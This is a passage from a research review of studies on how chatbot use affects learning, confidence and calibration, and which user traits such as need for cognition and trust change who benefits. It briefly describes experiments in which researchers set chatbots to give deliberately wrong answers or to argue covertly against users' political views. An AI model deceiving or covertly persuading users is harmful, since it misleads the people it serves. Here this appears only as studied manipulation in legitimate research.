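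The finding about knowledge is much weaker than the one about time. It comes from 6,698 answers, and the 95 percent interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2 to 44 percent. In the example, that is a loss of between half a percentage point and about 14 points. The answers also go back only to the middle of 2020, so the period before ChatGPT overlaps heavily with the pandemic. If remote teaching affected word problems and graph problems differently, the return to normal teaching could account for part of the change.

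Rismanchian and colleagues didn't observe AI use, and they measured study times in one group of students and placement test results in another, so they can't show that any particular student used a chatbot while practising and then failed a question. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which has a commercial interest in problem formats that chatbots can't easily solve.

The loss could grow over eleven quarters without individual students getting steadily worse. Each quarter, new students took the placement test, and more of them would have been using chatbots, so the total loss would grow even if each student who used one lost a fixed amount. The statistical model also assumes that the effect changes in a straight line after ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the loss accelerated or levelled off. The study supports the claim that students have been practising less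 and may be learning less, but it provides little evidence about whether the damage compounds.

### Longer randomised trials

Some researchers have randomised access to a chatbot for longer than a single session. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a trial with 2,379 undergraduates at a large American public university, some of whom had access to an AI tutor built into their course. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation on the course's online platform by 0.90.

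Because access was randomized, this result is important evidence that chatbots can displace study. But a final grade doesn't measure only unassisted performance, and students could have been less active on the platform partly because they were working with the tutor instead. The loss is also only about a quarter of the 1.4 standard deviations in the Chinese study, though the students, tools and outcomes differed.

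*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured changes in opinion rather than knowledge. Eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on universal basic income moved support by about 1 percentage point, while one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert effect showed no clear growth over the eight weeks, and the subject never came up for 40 percent of the people assigned to that chatbot.

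## Which traits change who benefits, and in which direction

Two of the results so far seem to point in opposite directions. Longer conversations were associated with larger knowledge gains among politically confident and reflective users, which would widen the gap between them and everyone else. In the Chinese county, the strongest students lost the most after they started using AI, which narrowed the gap between them and other students.

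### Widening and narrowing gaps

The knowledge gap hypothesis predicts that when the mass media cover a topic more heavily, people of higher socioeconomic status learn about it faster than others, so the knowledge gap widens. *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge* (Tichenor, Donohue and Olien, 1970) proposed it for news about public affairs and science, using education as the measure of status. Under the hypothesis, less educated people still learn, but more slowly.

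They gave five reasons. Educated people tend to read more easily, already know more about the topic, discuss it with more people, and seek out and remember news about it. Newspapers, which carried most of this news, also catered to their tastes. A chatbot removes some of these advantages, because it will explain a topic in simple words to anyone who asks. But people still have to want to ask, and it's easier to ask a good question about something familiar.

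One example comes from American polls on whether people would reach the moon. Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated people who expected this rose from under 20 percent to over 80 percent. Among people with only a grade-school education, it had reached just 38 percent by 1965. Another example comes from a newspaper strike in 1959. In a town that had gone a week without its papers, college-educated people on average answered 0.44 more questions correctly on an 11-question news quiz than people with a high-school education. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08. This fits the idea that newspapers widen the gap, but nobody had tested either town before the strike, and the town with the paper was smaller and better off.

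Later research mostly supports the hypothesis. Lind and Boomgaarden, in *What we do and don't know*, pooled studies published between 1966 and 2018 and found that more media information widens the divide between people with more and less education. But Jerit, Barabas and Bolsen, in *Citizens, Knowledge, and the Information Environment*, examined public knowledge of nearly 50 political issues and found that education made a negligible difference to knowledge of some of them. Some researchers have also found that television news helps less educated people more, but *Education, Need for Cognition, and Campaign Interest as Moderators of News Effects* (2005) found mixed support for this.

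The rival prediction is compression, in which the gap between stronger and weaker users shrinks. This can happen because a tool helps weaker users most or harms stronger users most. Suppose two students would score 70 and 40 without a chatbot. If they score 75 and 60 with it, the gap has halved. If they score 55 and 38, the gap has shrunk almost as much, but both students are worse off.

### What German voters said they learned

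*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for the welcome kind of compression in politics. In the week before the 2024 European Parliament election, 331 people in Germany used a chatbot that answered questions about the parties and compared users' opinions with party positions. They typically spent about ten minutes with it and sent 15 messages.

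Afterwards, participants rated how much their understanding of the political landscape had improved. People without a university degree had about twice the odds of giving a higher rating as people with a master's degree or more. Those with moderately low political self-efficacy (2 on a four-point scale) had about 2.5 times the odds of those at the top of the scale. People at the bottom had about 1.5 times the odds of those at the top, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

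These differences are in how much people felt they had learned, since nobody tested what they knew. The odds of giving a higher rating were about three times as high for people who thought AI was good for society as for people who thought it was bad. That difference was larger than the one for education, so the ratings may partly reflect how much people liked the chatbot. People with a master's degree may also have had less to learn from ten minutes of party comparisons, or have been harder to impress.

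### Students who are good with technology

Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, expected some students to be more prone than others to stop thinking for themselves. They surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their AI use, study habits and three traits: computer self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to use technology), risk tolerance (comfort with uncertain or unfamiliar features) and technophilic motivation (enjoyment of technology for its own sake).

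Students who scored higher on these traits, which universities usually welcome, used AI more. Each additional standard deviation of AI use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reported reflection and 0.41 less reported critical thinking. Neither previous experience with AI nor being further along in a degree detectably weakened these links.

The survey measured traits and AI use at the same time, so it is unclear which influences which. Students who don't much like reflecting may turn to AI more. One of the risk-tolerance questions also asked whether people avoid advanced AI features, and anyone who does will probably report using AI less, so part of the link between risk tolerance and AI use is built into the questions.

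Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports an effect of −0.17 for computer self-efficacy on reflection through AI use. But the top of the 95 percent interval for the link from self-efficacy to use is 0.14, and multiplying that by the link from use to reflection, −0.66, gives only about −0.09. Another figure, for students' need to understand what they study, is −0.21, but its interval runs from 0.09 to 0.34, so even its sign is in doubt.

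In a simpler comparison, students above the middle score on each trait also engaged less than those below it. The direction is therefore reasonably clear for reflection and critical thinking, but the link with computer self-efficacy is probably very weak.

### Students who doubt they can do the course

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2026) found that more confident students tended to use a chatbot less. The study followed 153 undergraduates through a course on mathematical proof at Carnegie Mellon University. The students rated four statements, such as "I'm certain I can understand the ideas taught in this course", from 1 to 7. They could then use a chatbot for homework and study, and separately request feedback on proofs they had written. Chen and colleagues counted the messages and requests from system logs.

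Among students with the same score on the previous exam, those with self-efficacy one point higher sent 39 percent fewer chatbot messages on average. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a score 3.02 points lower on the next exam, which students took without AI (95 percent interval 0.4 to 5.7 points lower).

In Chen and colleagues' model of how self-efficacy affects exam scores through chatbot use, a student one point lower in self-efficacy sent about 21 more messages. At 0.03 exam points per message, that is a difference of roughly 0.6 points. But the same student scored about 4.2 points lower for reasons unrelated to the previous exam or to use of either tool. If chatbot use did harm less confident students, it accounted for only a small part of their disadvantage.

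Asking for more help may not have harmed these students. Chen and colleagues controlled for earlier grades, but a student who became lost after the previous exam would probably both ask for more help and do worse on the next one. Less confident students also asked for more feedback on their own proofs, so they weren't simply trying to avoid the work.

The course also gave a randomly chosen half of the students access to both tools several weeks before the others. Early access raised homework scores by 2.56 points. On the following exam, the early group scored an estimated 2.47 points lower, but the margin of error was about 3 points, so the difference could be due to chance. This comparison is better evidence about the effect of access than the message counts, but it averages over all students and so doesn't show whether the effect varies with confidence.

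### Who follows a chatbot when it is wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) randomised whether a chatbot gave good advice. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles with tempting wrong answers, like the bat-and-ball problem. Most could consult a chatbot built into the survey. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each time with a short explanation.

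In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. People with access to it solved 71.0 percent when its advice was correct and 31.5 percent when its advice was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting the AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. The paper's abstract slightly overstates the fall caused by wrong advice, giving it as 15 points rather than 14.3.

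They also measured three traits:

- trust in AI, with three questions;
- need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thinking), with five questions;
- fluid intelligence (the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems), with a two-minute test.

Across the three experiments, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio measures how much people's success depended on the chatbot. It was about 45 for people one standard deviation above average in trust (2.81 times as large). It was about 13 for people equally far above average in need for cognition (0.83 times as large) and about 11 for people equally far above average in fluid intelligence (0.69 times as large). Even people who reasoned well or enjoyed thinking depended heavily on whether the chatbot was right.

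Users who depend less on the chatbot don't necessarily benefit more from it. In an invented example, a strong reasoner solves 70 percent of the puzzles alone, 80 percent with an accurate chatbot and 60 percent with a faulty one, while a weak reasoner solves 30, 70 and 15 percent. The accurate chatbot cuts the gap between them from 40 points to 10, and the faulty one widens it to 45. A chatbot can therefore narrow or widen the gap between strong and weak reasoners, depending on how often it is right. Measuring that change requires knowing how the same people would have done alone, but Shaw and Nave's main results on traits only compare accurate advice with faulty advice.

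The result for trust is large, but participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles. Spotting the chatbot's errors may therefore have lowered their trust, even if lower trust also helped them spot errors.

The evidence on need for cognition is less consistent. In the first experiment, people who scored higher on it consulted the chatbot less. In the second, people who rarely used the chatbot had a higher average score than regular users, with a very small reported p-value. But that test has over 2,400 degrees of freedom in an experiment with 485 people, which suggests that the analysis counted each puzzle as a separate person. A regression in the same experiment found no clear link (p = 0.101). Need for cognition also did not clearly predict, in either experiment, whether people followed the chatbot's advice once they had asked for it.

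In the pooled data, people high in need for cognition or fluid intelligence were more likely to reject a wrong answer and replace it with the right one. This measure partly tests whether they could solve the puzzle, and people with high fluid intelligence are generally better at that anyway.

Circumstances mattered as well as traits. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents for each correct answer, plus entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20.0 percent among everyone else.

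### Enjoying thought and judging AI critically

Need for cognition also appears to protect against problematic use, according to *From cognitive need to problematic use* (Kong, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 452 students at a Chinese university twice, four weeks apart. All of the students used AI for their studies at least weekly. The measure of problematic use included statements such as "I find it difficult to stop using Generative AI".

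Students with a lower need for cognition reported more problematic use four weeks later (a correlation of −0.28). Kong and colleagues propose that these students feel more relief when AI solves a hard problem, so they start using it to avoid difficulty and then struggle to stop. The data fit this account but can't show which came first, because the wish to avoid difficulty was measured at the same time as problematic use. The students averaged 4.25 out of 5 on need for cognition. A student one standard deviation below average would still have scored about 3.4, above the middle of the scale, so the study included few people who dislike thinking.

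The link between wanting to avoid difficulty and problematic use was weaker among students with high AI literacy, which this study defines as the ability to evaluate AI's output and use it ethically. A one-standard-deviation stronger wish to avoid difficulty went with 0.42 standard deviations more problematic use among students with low literacy, and 0.18 among those with high literacy. Kong and colleagues write that literacy "neutralized dependency risks" because the smaller figure isn't statistically significant (p = 0.061). That is too strong, since the estimate is still 0.18. But the difference between the two groups is significant (p = 0.021), so there is some evidence that literacy helps.

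The students rated their own literacy, for instance how well they could judge whether AI's information was accurate. The scale therefore measures confidence as much as skill. A student who overestimates their ability to catch errors would get a high score.

### The traits compared

The last column shows what went with having more of the trait.

| Study | Trait | How measured | Outcome | Direction |
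|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniturewala and colleagues | Political efficacy | Questionnaire | Gain on a knowledge test | Larger gains with longer conversations |
| Zhu and colleagues | Education | Questionnaire | Self-rated knowledge gain | Smaller gain |
| Zhu and colleagues | Political self-efficacy | Questionnaire | Self-rated knowledge gain | Smaller gain at the top of the scale than at moderately low levels |
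| Choudhuri and colleagues | Computer self-efficacy, risk tolerance, enjoyment of technology | Questionnaire | Self-rated reflection and critical thinking | Less of both, through more AI use |
| Chen and colleagues | Confidence in the course | Questionnaire | Exam score without AI | Higher score, slightly through less chatbot use |
| Shaw and Nave | Trust in AI | Questionnaire after the task | Puzzles solved with a chatbot available | Much more dependent on the chatbot being right |
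| Shaw and Nave | Need for cognition | Questionnaire after the task | Puzzles solved with a chatbot available | Slightly less dependent on the chatbot being right |
| Shaw and Nave | Fluid intelligence | Timed test | Puzzles solved with a chatbot available | Less dependent on the chatbot being right |
| Kong and colleagues | Need for cognition | Questionnaire | Self-rated problematic use | Less problematic use |
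| Kong and colleagues | AI literacy | Self-rating | Self-rated problematic use | Less problematic use, especially among students who want to avoid difficulty |
| Strömberg and colleagues | Earlier achievement | School exams | Later exam scores | Larger losses |

The results look fairly consistent for need for cognition and trust in AI, but they are contradictory for confidence. People who enjoy thinking seem somewhat less likely to rely on a chatbot, while people who trust AI use it more and follow its advice more often, a pattern that also appears in Choudhuri and colleagues' survey.

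### Confidence in the subject and confidence with the tool

The studies measured different kinds of confidence, which explains part of the contradiction. Confidence in the course went with less use, which makes sense because a student who expects to manage a proof alone has little reason to ask a chatbot. It also makes sense that confidence with technology went with more use, since students who are comfortable with computers have little reason to avoid one. A student could easily have both kinds of confidence, and neither study measured them together, so it isn't clear which would matter more.

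AI literacy was associated with less problematic use, even though it is a kind of confidence with the tool. The choice of questions may explain this. Kong and colleagues removed two questions about technical skill and kept those about evaluating what AI produces. People who know how to get answers from a chatbot can rely on it more easily, but a habit of checking those answers slows them down.

Political efficacy is a form of confidence in a subject, so politically confident people might ask a chatbot about politics less. Furniturewala and colleagues couldn't test this because everyone in their study had agreed to talk with a chatbot.

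### Self-reports and tests

The studies also measure different outcomes. Three of the surveys rely on people's ratings of their own learning, thinking or problematic use. Excluding those ratings would remove the evidence that technically confident students disengage and that less educated voters gain more.

The remaining results are somewhat more consistent. Politically confident users gained more on a knowledge test when they talked for longer, and students who were confident in their mathematics scored higher on an exam. The main exception is the Chinese study, which also used real exams, but strong students may have lost more there because they had more to lose. If every student learned 20 percent less, someone who would have scored 90 would lose 18 points and someone who would have scored 60 would lose 12. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 24, even though AI had reduced both students'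 learning by the same proportion.

Self-reports are useful for things a test can't show, such as whether someone finds it hard to stop using AI. But people's ratings of their own critical thinking depend on their standards. A student who thinks carefully may notice more lapses and rate themselves lower than one who rarely checks anything.

### Using a chatbot more and gaining more from each use

The most important distinction is between how much people use a chatbot and what each use does to them. As a rough approximation:

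total effect = amount of use × effect per use

A trait can change either part. *Raising the floor or closing the gap?* makes a similar point about news. Gaps in political knowledge can persist even if everyone learns from the news, particularly if people inclined to seek it out learn a different amount than others do.

Choudhuri and colleagues describe technically confident students as "particularly susceptible" to disengaging when they use AI, but their model tests only whether such students use it more. Heavier use alone could make these students disengage more, even if the same amount of use affects them no more than it affects others. Chen and colleagues' calculation likewise assumes that each message has the same effect on every student.

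Furniturewala and colleagues studied the other part, the gain per turn, so their result can be right even if less confident voters gain more overall, as the participants in Zhu and colleagues' study believed. Suppose less confident users gain two points in the first five turns and nothing in the next five, while confident users gain one point in each set of five. The extra turns help only the confident users, but both groups gain two points in total.

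The distinction also explains how the same trait can help in one setting and do harm in another. A trait that makes people use a chatbot more will help them if each use teaches them something, but will hold them back if each use replaces practice.

Testing whether a trait changes the effect per use requires randomised access and a measure of the trait taken beforehand. Chen and colleagues randomised access and had students rate their confidence before the early group received the chatbot. But they report only the average effect of early access, not whether it differed between confident and less confident students. With about 75 students in each group, they could have detected only a large difference.

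## Whether feeling informed matches being informed

How much people use a chatbot, and what they get from each use, depends partly on whether they choose to ask again, check an answer or stop. They can't see their test scores while they chat, so they decide based on how well they think they understand. Someone who feels informed before they are will stop too soon, and over a year of daily questions that could leave many gaps in what they know.

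In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts* (2025), one participant used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to research AI's effect on education. They stopped after one query, explaining, "I felt that was enough information for me to understand". They also thought they knew the topic well because they often used AI tools, so habitual use may itself make people feel informed. Another participant also stopped early, but because the answers had become repetitive.

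Psychologists have long known that people overestimate how well they understand things. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how a zipper works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) argues that a chatbot's fluent, well-organised answers produce the same illusion, so users see less need to check elsewhere. This claim is plausible, but it isn't based on measurements of what users do.

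CNTI's *Chatbots for News* (2026), an interview study, found that most people who get news from chatbots also use news sites, search engines and official sources, even though they generally trust chatbots and few know much about how chatbots work. Some users also come away unsure what to believe. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), about a third of American adults who get news this way struggle to separate true claims from false ones.

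### Calibration

A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often they are right. If they are 70 percent sure of each of a hundred answers, about 70 of those answers should be correct.

Suppose Ana and Ben each talk to a chatbot about an election and then take a ten-question test. Both get six right, so a knowledge test alone would show no difference between them. Ana was 60 percent sure of each answer, which matches her score, but Ben was 90 percent sure of each, so he is overconfident by 30 points. If they both look up any answer they are less than 70 percent sure of, Ana will check all ten and find her four mistakes, while Ben will check none and miss his.

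Ana is well calibrated, but she has to check all ten answers to find her four mistakes. Carla also gets six right, but she is 80 percent sure of five answers, of which four are right, and 40 percent sure of the other five, of which two are right. Her average confidence is 60 percent, the same as Ana's, but she can find three of her four mistakes by checking only the five answers she doubts. Whether people are less confident in their wrong answers matters a great deal when they are deciding what to check, and average confidence doesn't measure it.

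Most of the studies below don't measure calibration this precisely. They ask people to rate their understanding or confidence on a scale, and a rise from 4 to 5 on such a scale can't be compared directly with a rise from 50 to 60 percent on a test. Ratings can show whether confidence and knowledge move in the same direction, but not how many users resemble Ben.

### News through a chatbot

In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala measured both knowledge and confidence. They first audited 592,008 articles that Google News and GPT-4o News returned for over 80,000 political queries about eleven countries. GPT-4o News used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to write queries for a news database and rank the results. Its articles were less relevant and more controversial than those from Google News, but slightly less partisan.

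The researchers then randomly assigned 921 people in the United States and India to one of four formats. Each person received either a list of articles or a chatbot to discuss the articles with, and the articles came from either GPT-4o News or Google News.

An abstract of the study, titled *The News with ChatGPT*, states that people exposed to GPT-4o "reported higher knowledge gains" but were worse at telling false claims from true ones, particularly when they used the chatbot. The supplementary material shows that the study measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions that had right and wrong answers, so "reported" doesn't mean that people only felt better informed.

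The table gives differences, in standard deviations, from the remaining group, which presumably saw the Google News list. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

| Format | Tested knowledge | Confidence | Rated understanding | Misinformation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o News, list | +0.05 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| GPT-4o News, chatbot | +0.41* | +0.19* | +0.03 | −0.19* |
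| Google News, chatbot | +0.33* | +0.18* | +0.06 | −0.06 |

People learned more when they had a chatbot, whichever search had supplied the articles. The GPT-4o articles made no clear difference by themselves. Both versions of the chatbot ran on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, not GPT-4o. The chatbot also had the test questions, so unlike a list of articles, it could steer the conversation towards the answers.

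Confidence rose only about half as much as knowledge, and ratings of understanding hardly changed. If chatbots mainly made people feel informed without informing them, one would expect both to rise more than knowledge. These are group averages, so some people could still have become much more confident without learning anything.

The misinformation finding is harder to interpret because the supplement labels the same outcome as susceptibility to misinformation in one table, where a lower score is better, and as discernment in another, where a lower score is worse. The direction of the main finding depends on which label is right.

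The results by gender don't settle whether the misinformation score measures discernment or susceptibility, because neither reading fits both of the abstract's claims. With the GPT-4o News chatbot, men's scores were about 0.33 lower than those of men in the comparison group, while women's were 0.09 higher. If a higher score means better discernment, the chatbot made people worse at spotting falsehoods on average, as the abstract states, but the decline was among men, whereas the abstract reports a greater decline among people who weren't men. If a higher score means greater susceptibility, women did fare worse than men, but the chatbot made people less susceptible on average.

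Discernment is slightly more likely, because people with higher cognitive ability tended to score higher on this outcome. Even then, the evidence that conversation caused the fall is weak, because the GPT-4o articles were associated with almost as large a fall when people only saw them in a list (−0.15, versus −0.19 in conversation).

The gender difference in knowledge is clearer, at least for one chatbot. Women who used the Google News chatbot gained 0.75 standard deviations more than women in the comparison group, while men who used it gained 0.12 more than men in the comparison group. For the GPT-4o News chatbot, the figures were 0.62 for women and 0.31 for men, a difference that could be due to chance.

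### Where the 397 conversations came from

The 397 political conversations that Furniturewala and colleagues analysed very probably come from this experiment. Both studies used a chatbot called Arthos with the same model and settings, and their sample test questions match word for word. The conversations were in English and Spanish in the United States and in English in India, which matches three of the experiment's four samples (the fourth was in Hindi). However, neither document mentions the connection, and the conversations come from only 152 people, whereas about half of the 652 people in the three matching samples should have had a chatbot.

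If the data overlap, the two studies shouldn't count as separate evidence that people learn from this chatbot. The experiment included a group that answered the questions twice without a chat, which the analysis of conversations lacked. Since that group gained less, seeing the questions beforehand probably doesn't explain all the gains in the 397 conversations.

In the experiment, having a chatbot raised both confidence and knowledge. Among people who all had one, those who received more explanation gained more confidence but showed no sign of learning more. These findings can both be true if conversation helps people learn but long explanations mostly reassure them.

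### Summaries and web links

A multiple-choice test can miss differences in how deeply people understand something. Melumad and Yun (2025), in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, studied depth by having people learn about a topic and then write advice on it. They ran seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total, and Hedrih (2026), in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, describes the first four:

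- In the first, 1,104 people used either ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden, then wrote advice for an imaginary friend.
- In the second, 1,979 people did the same task but could type only one query. Everyone received the same prepared information, either as a series of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary.
- In the third, people researched healthier living with either ordinary Google results or Google's AI Overview, a summary that the search engine generates.
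- In the fourth, other people rated the advice from the third.

People who learned from AI summaries spent less time on the topic and on writing. Their advice was shorter and more alike from person to person, and recipients were less likely to adopt it. The second experiment rules out worse information from ChatGPT as the explanation. The third makes it unlikely that people were reacting to the ChatGPT brand.

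Melumad and Yun think the summary itself makes people's knowledge shallower, because it spares them the work of finding sources and putting them together. People still said their knowledge was shallower when the summaries included live links to websites.

The abstract gives the direction of these differences but not their size, so we can't tell whether they are larger or smaller than the effects on test scores in other studies. With samples of over a thousand, a difference can be statistically significant but too small to notice in anyone's advice.

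Short advice is also an imperfect sign of shallow knowledge. Someone who knows a lot about tomatoes may write two lines because they are in a hurry, and participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice.

In the experiments described in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search* (Melumad, 2025), people who used AI summaries reported learning fewer new things than people who used web links, and felt less ownership of their advice. On average, they seem to have noticed that they had learned less, even though Melumad writes that getting a polished answer "feels like effortless learning". The experiments are therefore evidence that summaries can make learning shallower, but not that users are unaware of it.

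The second and third experiments also tested single summaries rather than conversations. Allowing only one query was necessary to keep the information identical, but it removed the follow-up questions that are supposed to make a chatbot useful for learning.

### Why studies of confidence disagree

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) provides the clearest case of people feeling informed without having learned much. The study, which had 85 participants, compared a standard chatbot with three designs meant to make people think. With the standard chatbot, participants had a strong sense of understanding but scored lowest on actual learning.

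Other studies did not find that AI made people more overconfident. The BallotBot voter-guide chatbot reduced overconfidence, and Taylor and Richey found no substantive difference in learning or confidence between ChatGPT users and Google users. Students in Contractor and Reyes's study learned more with AI but didn't rate their knowledge any higher.

The disagreement may depend partly on whether people still had the chatbot when they rated their confidence. BallotBot users did, as did the AI users in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which compared novices working on biology problems with and without AI. Both groups of novices were badly overconfident. The AI users were more confident throughout, but their confidence was closer to their actual performance.

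That improvement doesn't necessarily mean that AI users judged their own knowledge better. Suppose people without AI are 60 percent confident and get 20 percent right, while people with AI are 70 percent confident and get 50 percent right. The gap between confidence and accuracy falls from 40 points to 20 because the chatbot has raised the scores. Without the chatbot, someone who is still 70 percent confident could be more overconfident than before they used it. A voter using BallotBot can reasonably be sure of an answer that they would get wrong without it in the voting booth.

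Question difficulty matters for much the same reason. A person who is 75 percent sure of every answer looks overconfident on a hard test, where they get 50 percent right, and underconfident on an easy one, where they get 90 percent right. BallotBot users gave fewer wrong answers to the in-depth questions, so they had fewer chances to be sure of a wrong answer. That alone could explain some of the fall in overconfidence.

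The sources differed too. BallotBot's official guide contained the answers, so users were usually right to trust the chatbot. Someone asking a general chatbot about a disputed news story has less reason to trust it, and a summary may hide disagreements they would have seen by opening several websites. None of these studies varied only the sources, so this explanation is a guess.

There is better evidence that people judge their understanding more accurately after having to use what they learned. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) tested people who had watched explanatory science videos. The lowest scorers overestimated their understanding most, although sorting people by a single test tends to produce some of this pattern, because the bottom group includes people who were unlucky that day. Demanding tasks after the video seemed to bring people's self-assessments closer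 to their actual knowledge. Eleftheriou and colleagues' results fit this, since perceived and actual understanding matched best in the version built around "future-self explanations", which also took more mental effort.

In everyday use, nobody sets people a task after a conversation, so they may go months without finding out what they misunderstood. In Zhu and colleagues' study of German voters, the odds of reporting a larger knowledge gain were about 2.4 times as high for daily chatbot users as for people who rarely or never used chatbots. The daily users may have been better at asking questions, or they may have grown used to feeling informed after a chat. A short test of what both groups knew about the parties would have helped distinguish these explanations.

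## Whether the chatbot's design can make up for differences between users

Developers could build a chatbot that checks what users have understood, asks them to try a problem before it helps, or shows them how much of the work it has done for them. Whether these features would help the people who gain least from ordinary chatbots depends on why others gain more.

Reflective users may learn more only because they stop to think about what they don't understand. If so, a chatbot that prompts everyone to do this should help less reflective users most, since reflective users do it already. But reflective users may also know more beforehand or reason better, and a prompt can't supply either advantage. Prompts could even widen the gap if using them well takes habits that some users lack.

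A better average score can't distinguish these possibilities. In this invented example, three redesigned chatbots all raise the average from 60 to 65.

| Chatbot | Less reflective user | More reflective user | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 50 | 70 | 20 |
| Redesigned, helps both equally | 55 | 75 | 20 |
| Redesigned, helps the less reflective user | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Redesigned, helps the more reflective user | 50 | 80 | 30 |

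To find out which of these has happened, researchers have to test for an interaction. This is the d term in the earlier equation, with the chatbot's design replacing conversation length. If the design narrows the gap, d is negative. When the redesign helps only the less reflective user, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, so d is −10.

### Hints instead of answers

The Turkish mathematics trial mentioned earlier, reported by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, compared a redesigned chatbot with a plain one. Nearly 1,000 high-school students took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised and took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise with only their books and notes, with plain GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints. They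 ran the trial in autumn 2023, so it is early evidence.

The hint version's instructions included the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, which teachers had written. The instructions also required the chatbot to ask for the student's own work first and never to give the full solution.

| Practised with | Change in practice score | Change in unassisted exam score |
|---|---|---|
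| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% |
| Hint version | +127% | −1% (not detectable) |

The changes are relative to the scores of students without a chatbot, who averaged 28 percent in practice and 32 percent on the exam. The plain chatbot therefore lowered exam scores by about five points out of 100. The estimated drop with the hint version was 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5. Because the researchers assigned the hints at random, this is better evidence for hints than Liu and colleagues' comparison, in which people chose for themselves.

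The hint version was also more accurate, though. The plain chatbot got the practice problems right only 51 percent of the time, which seems to explain why it helped less during practice. On problems the plain chatbot always got right, the estimates suggest that students did about as well with either version. A current model would make far fewer mistakes in high-school mathematics, so a plain chatbot would now probably make practice scores look even better.

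Bastani and colleagues attribute the exam loss to copying. Students most often asked the plain chatbot, "What is the answer?", and its reasoning errors on a practice problem didn't clearly lower scores on the matching exam problem. This explanation is plausible, but their estimates don't rule out that the errors also mattered. The estimates imply that students would have lost 3.5 points if the chatbot had always been right, with a margin of error of about five points.

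Students also sent the hint version more messages per problem than they sent the plain chatbot, and more of their conversations consisted entirely of attempts and requests for help. Yet these students did no better on the exam than students who had only books and notes. They believed they had done better, so the hints didn't help them judge their own learning either.

There is little sign that hints closed the gap between students. Both chatbots made practice scores more equal, but neither had a significant effect on how unequal the exam scores were. Even the practice result is hard to interpret, because the researchers measured inequality with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each student's share of the total score. If two students score 20 and 40 and a chatbot adds 36 points to each, the index falls from 0.56 to 0.51, although the students are still 20 points apart.

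As planned, Bastani and colleagues also tested whether the effects differed between types of student, and found "limited to no support" for this. The student characteristics in their main table include earlier grades, enjoyment of class and hours of study, but not reflectiveness.

Withholding answers may also work less well outside a supervised classroom. Staff in the Turkish trial kept students from opening other websites, whereas a student at home can get the answer from another chatbot. Maier and colleagues cite research in which students got around such restrictions, and other research in which withholding answers demotivated weaker learners and made them more dependent on the system. If weaker learners often react this way, hints could help them less than other students, even though they need the practice most.

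### A physics tutor and a well-taught class

A purpose-built tutor may be able to improve learning as well as prevent a loss. In a randomised trial published in 2025, Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues found that students learned more with a chatbot called PS2 Pal than with active teaching in a Harvard physics course.

Students in the classroom worked on problems with their peers, got feedback from the lecturer, and heard explanations after they had struggled a little. According to the public broadcaster KQED, students using the chatbot did the same activities, and Kestin gave the chatbot the feedback notes intended for the class. It was instructed to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer. The classroom was a demanding comparison, since Miller describes the course as "very, very well taught" in the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics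 course. Engagement doubled* (2024).

Because both groups did the same activities, better material probably doesn't explain the result. But working with a chatbot differs from sitting in a class in many other ways, and the trial had no group with a plain chatbot, so it can't show how much the instruction to try first contributed. The main result is an average for students at a highly selective university, and it doesn't show whether the less prepared students caught up. The researchers recommend using the tutor to introduce difficult material before class, which would leave class time for more advanced problem-solving.

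### Showing people what they delegate

In the fraction experiment by Maier and colleagues, people could keep asking for complete answers. The feedback was a short note after each problem that described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice on the next problem. A language model wrote the notes and was instructed not to tell people to use the assistant less.

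About 38 percent of the people who received notes asked for at least one complete answer, almost the same as the 39 percent with the plain assistant. But people with notes who had delegated one problem were less likely to delegate the next, doing so 55.9 percent of the time compared with 69.7 percent for those without notes (p = 0.040).

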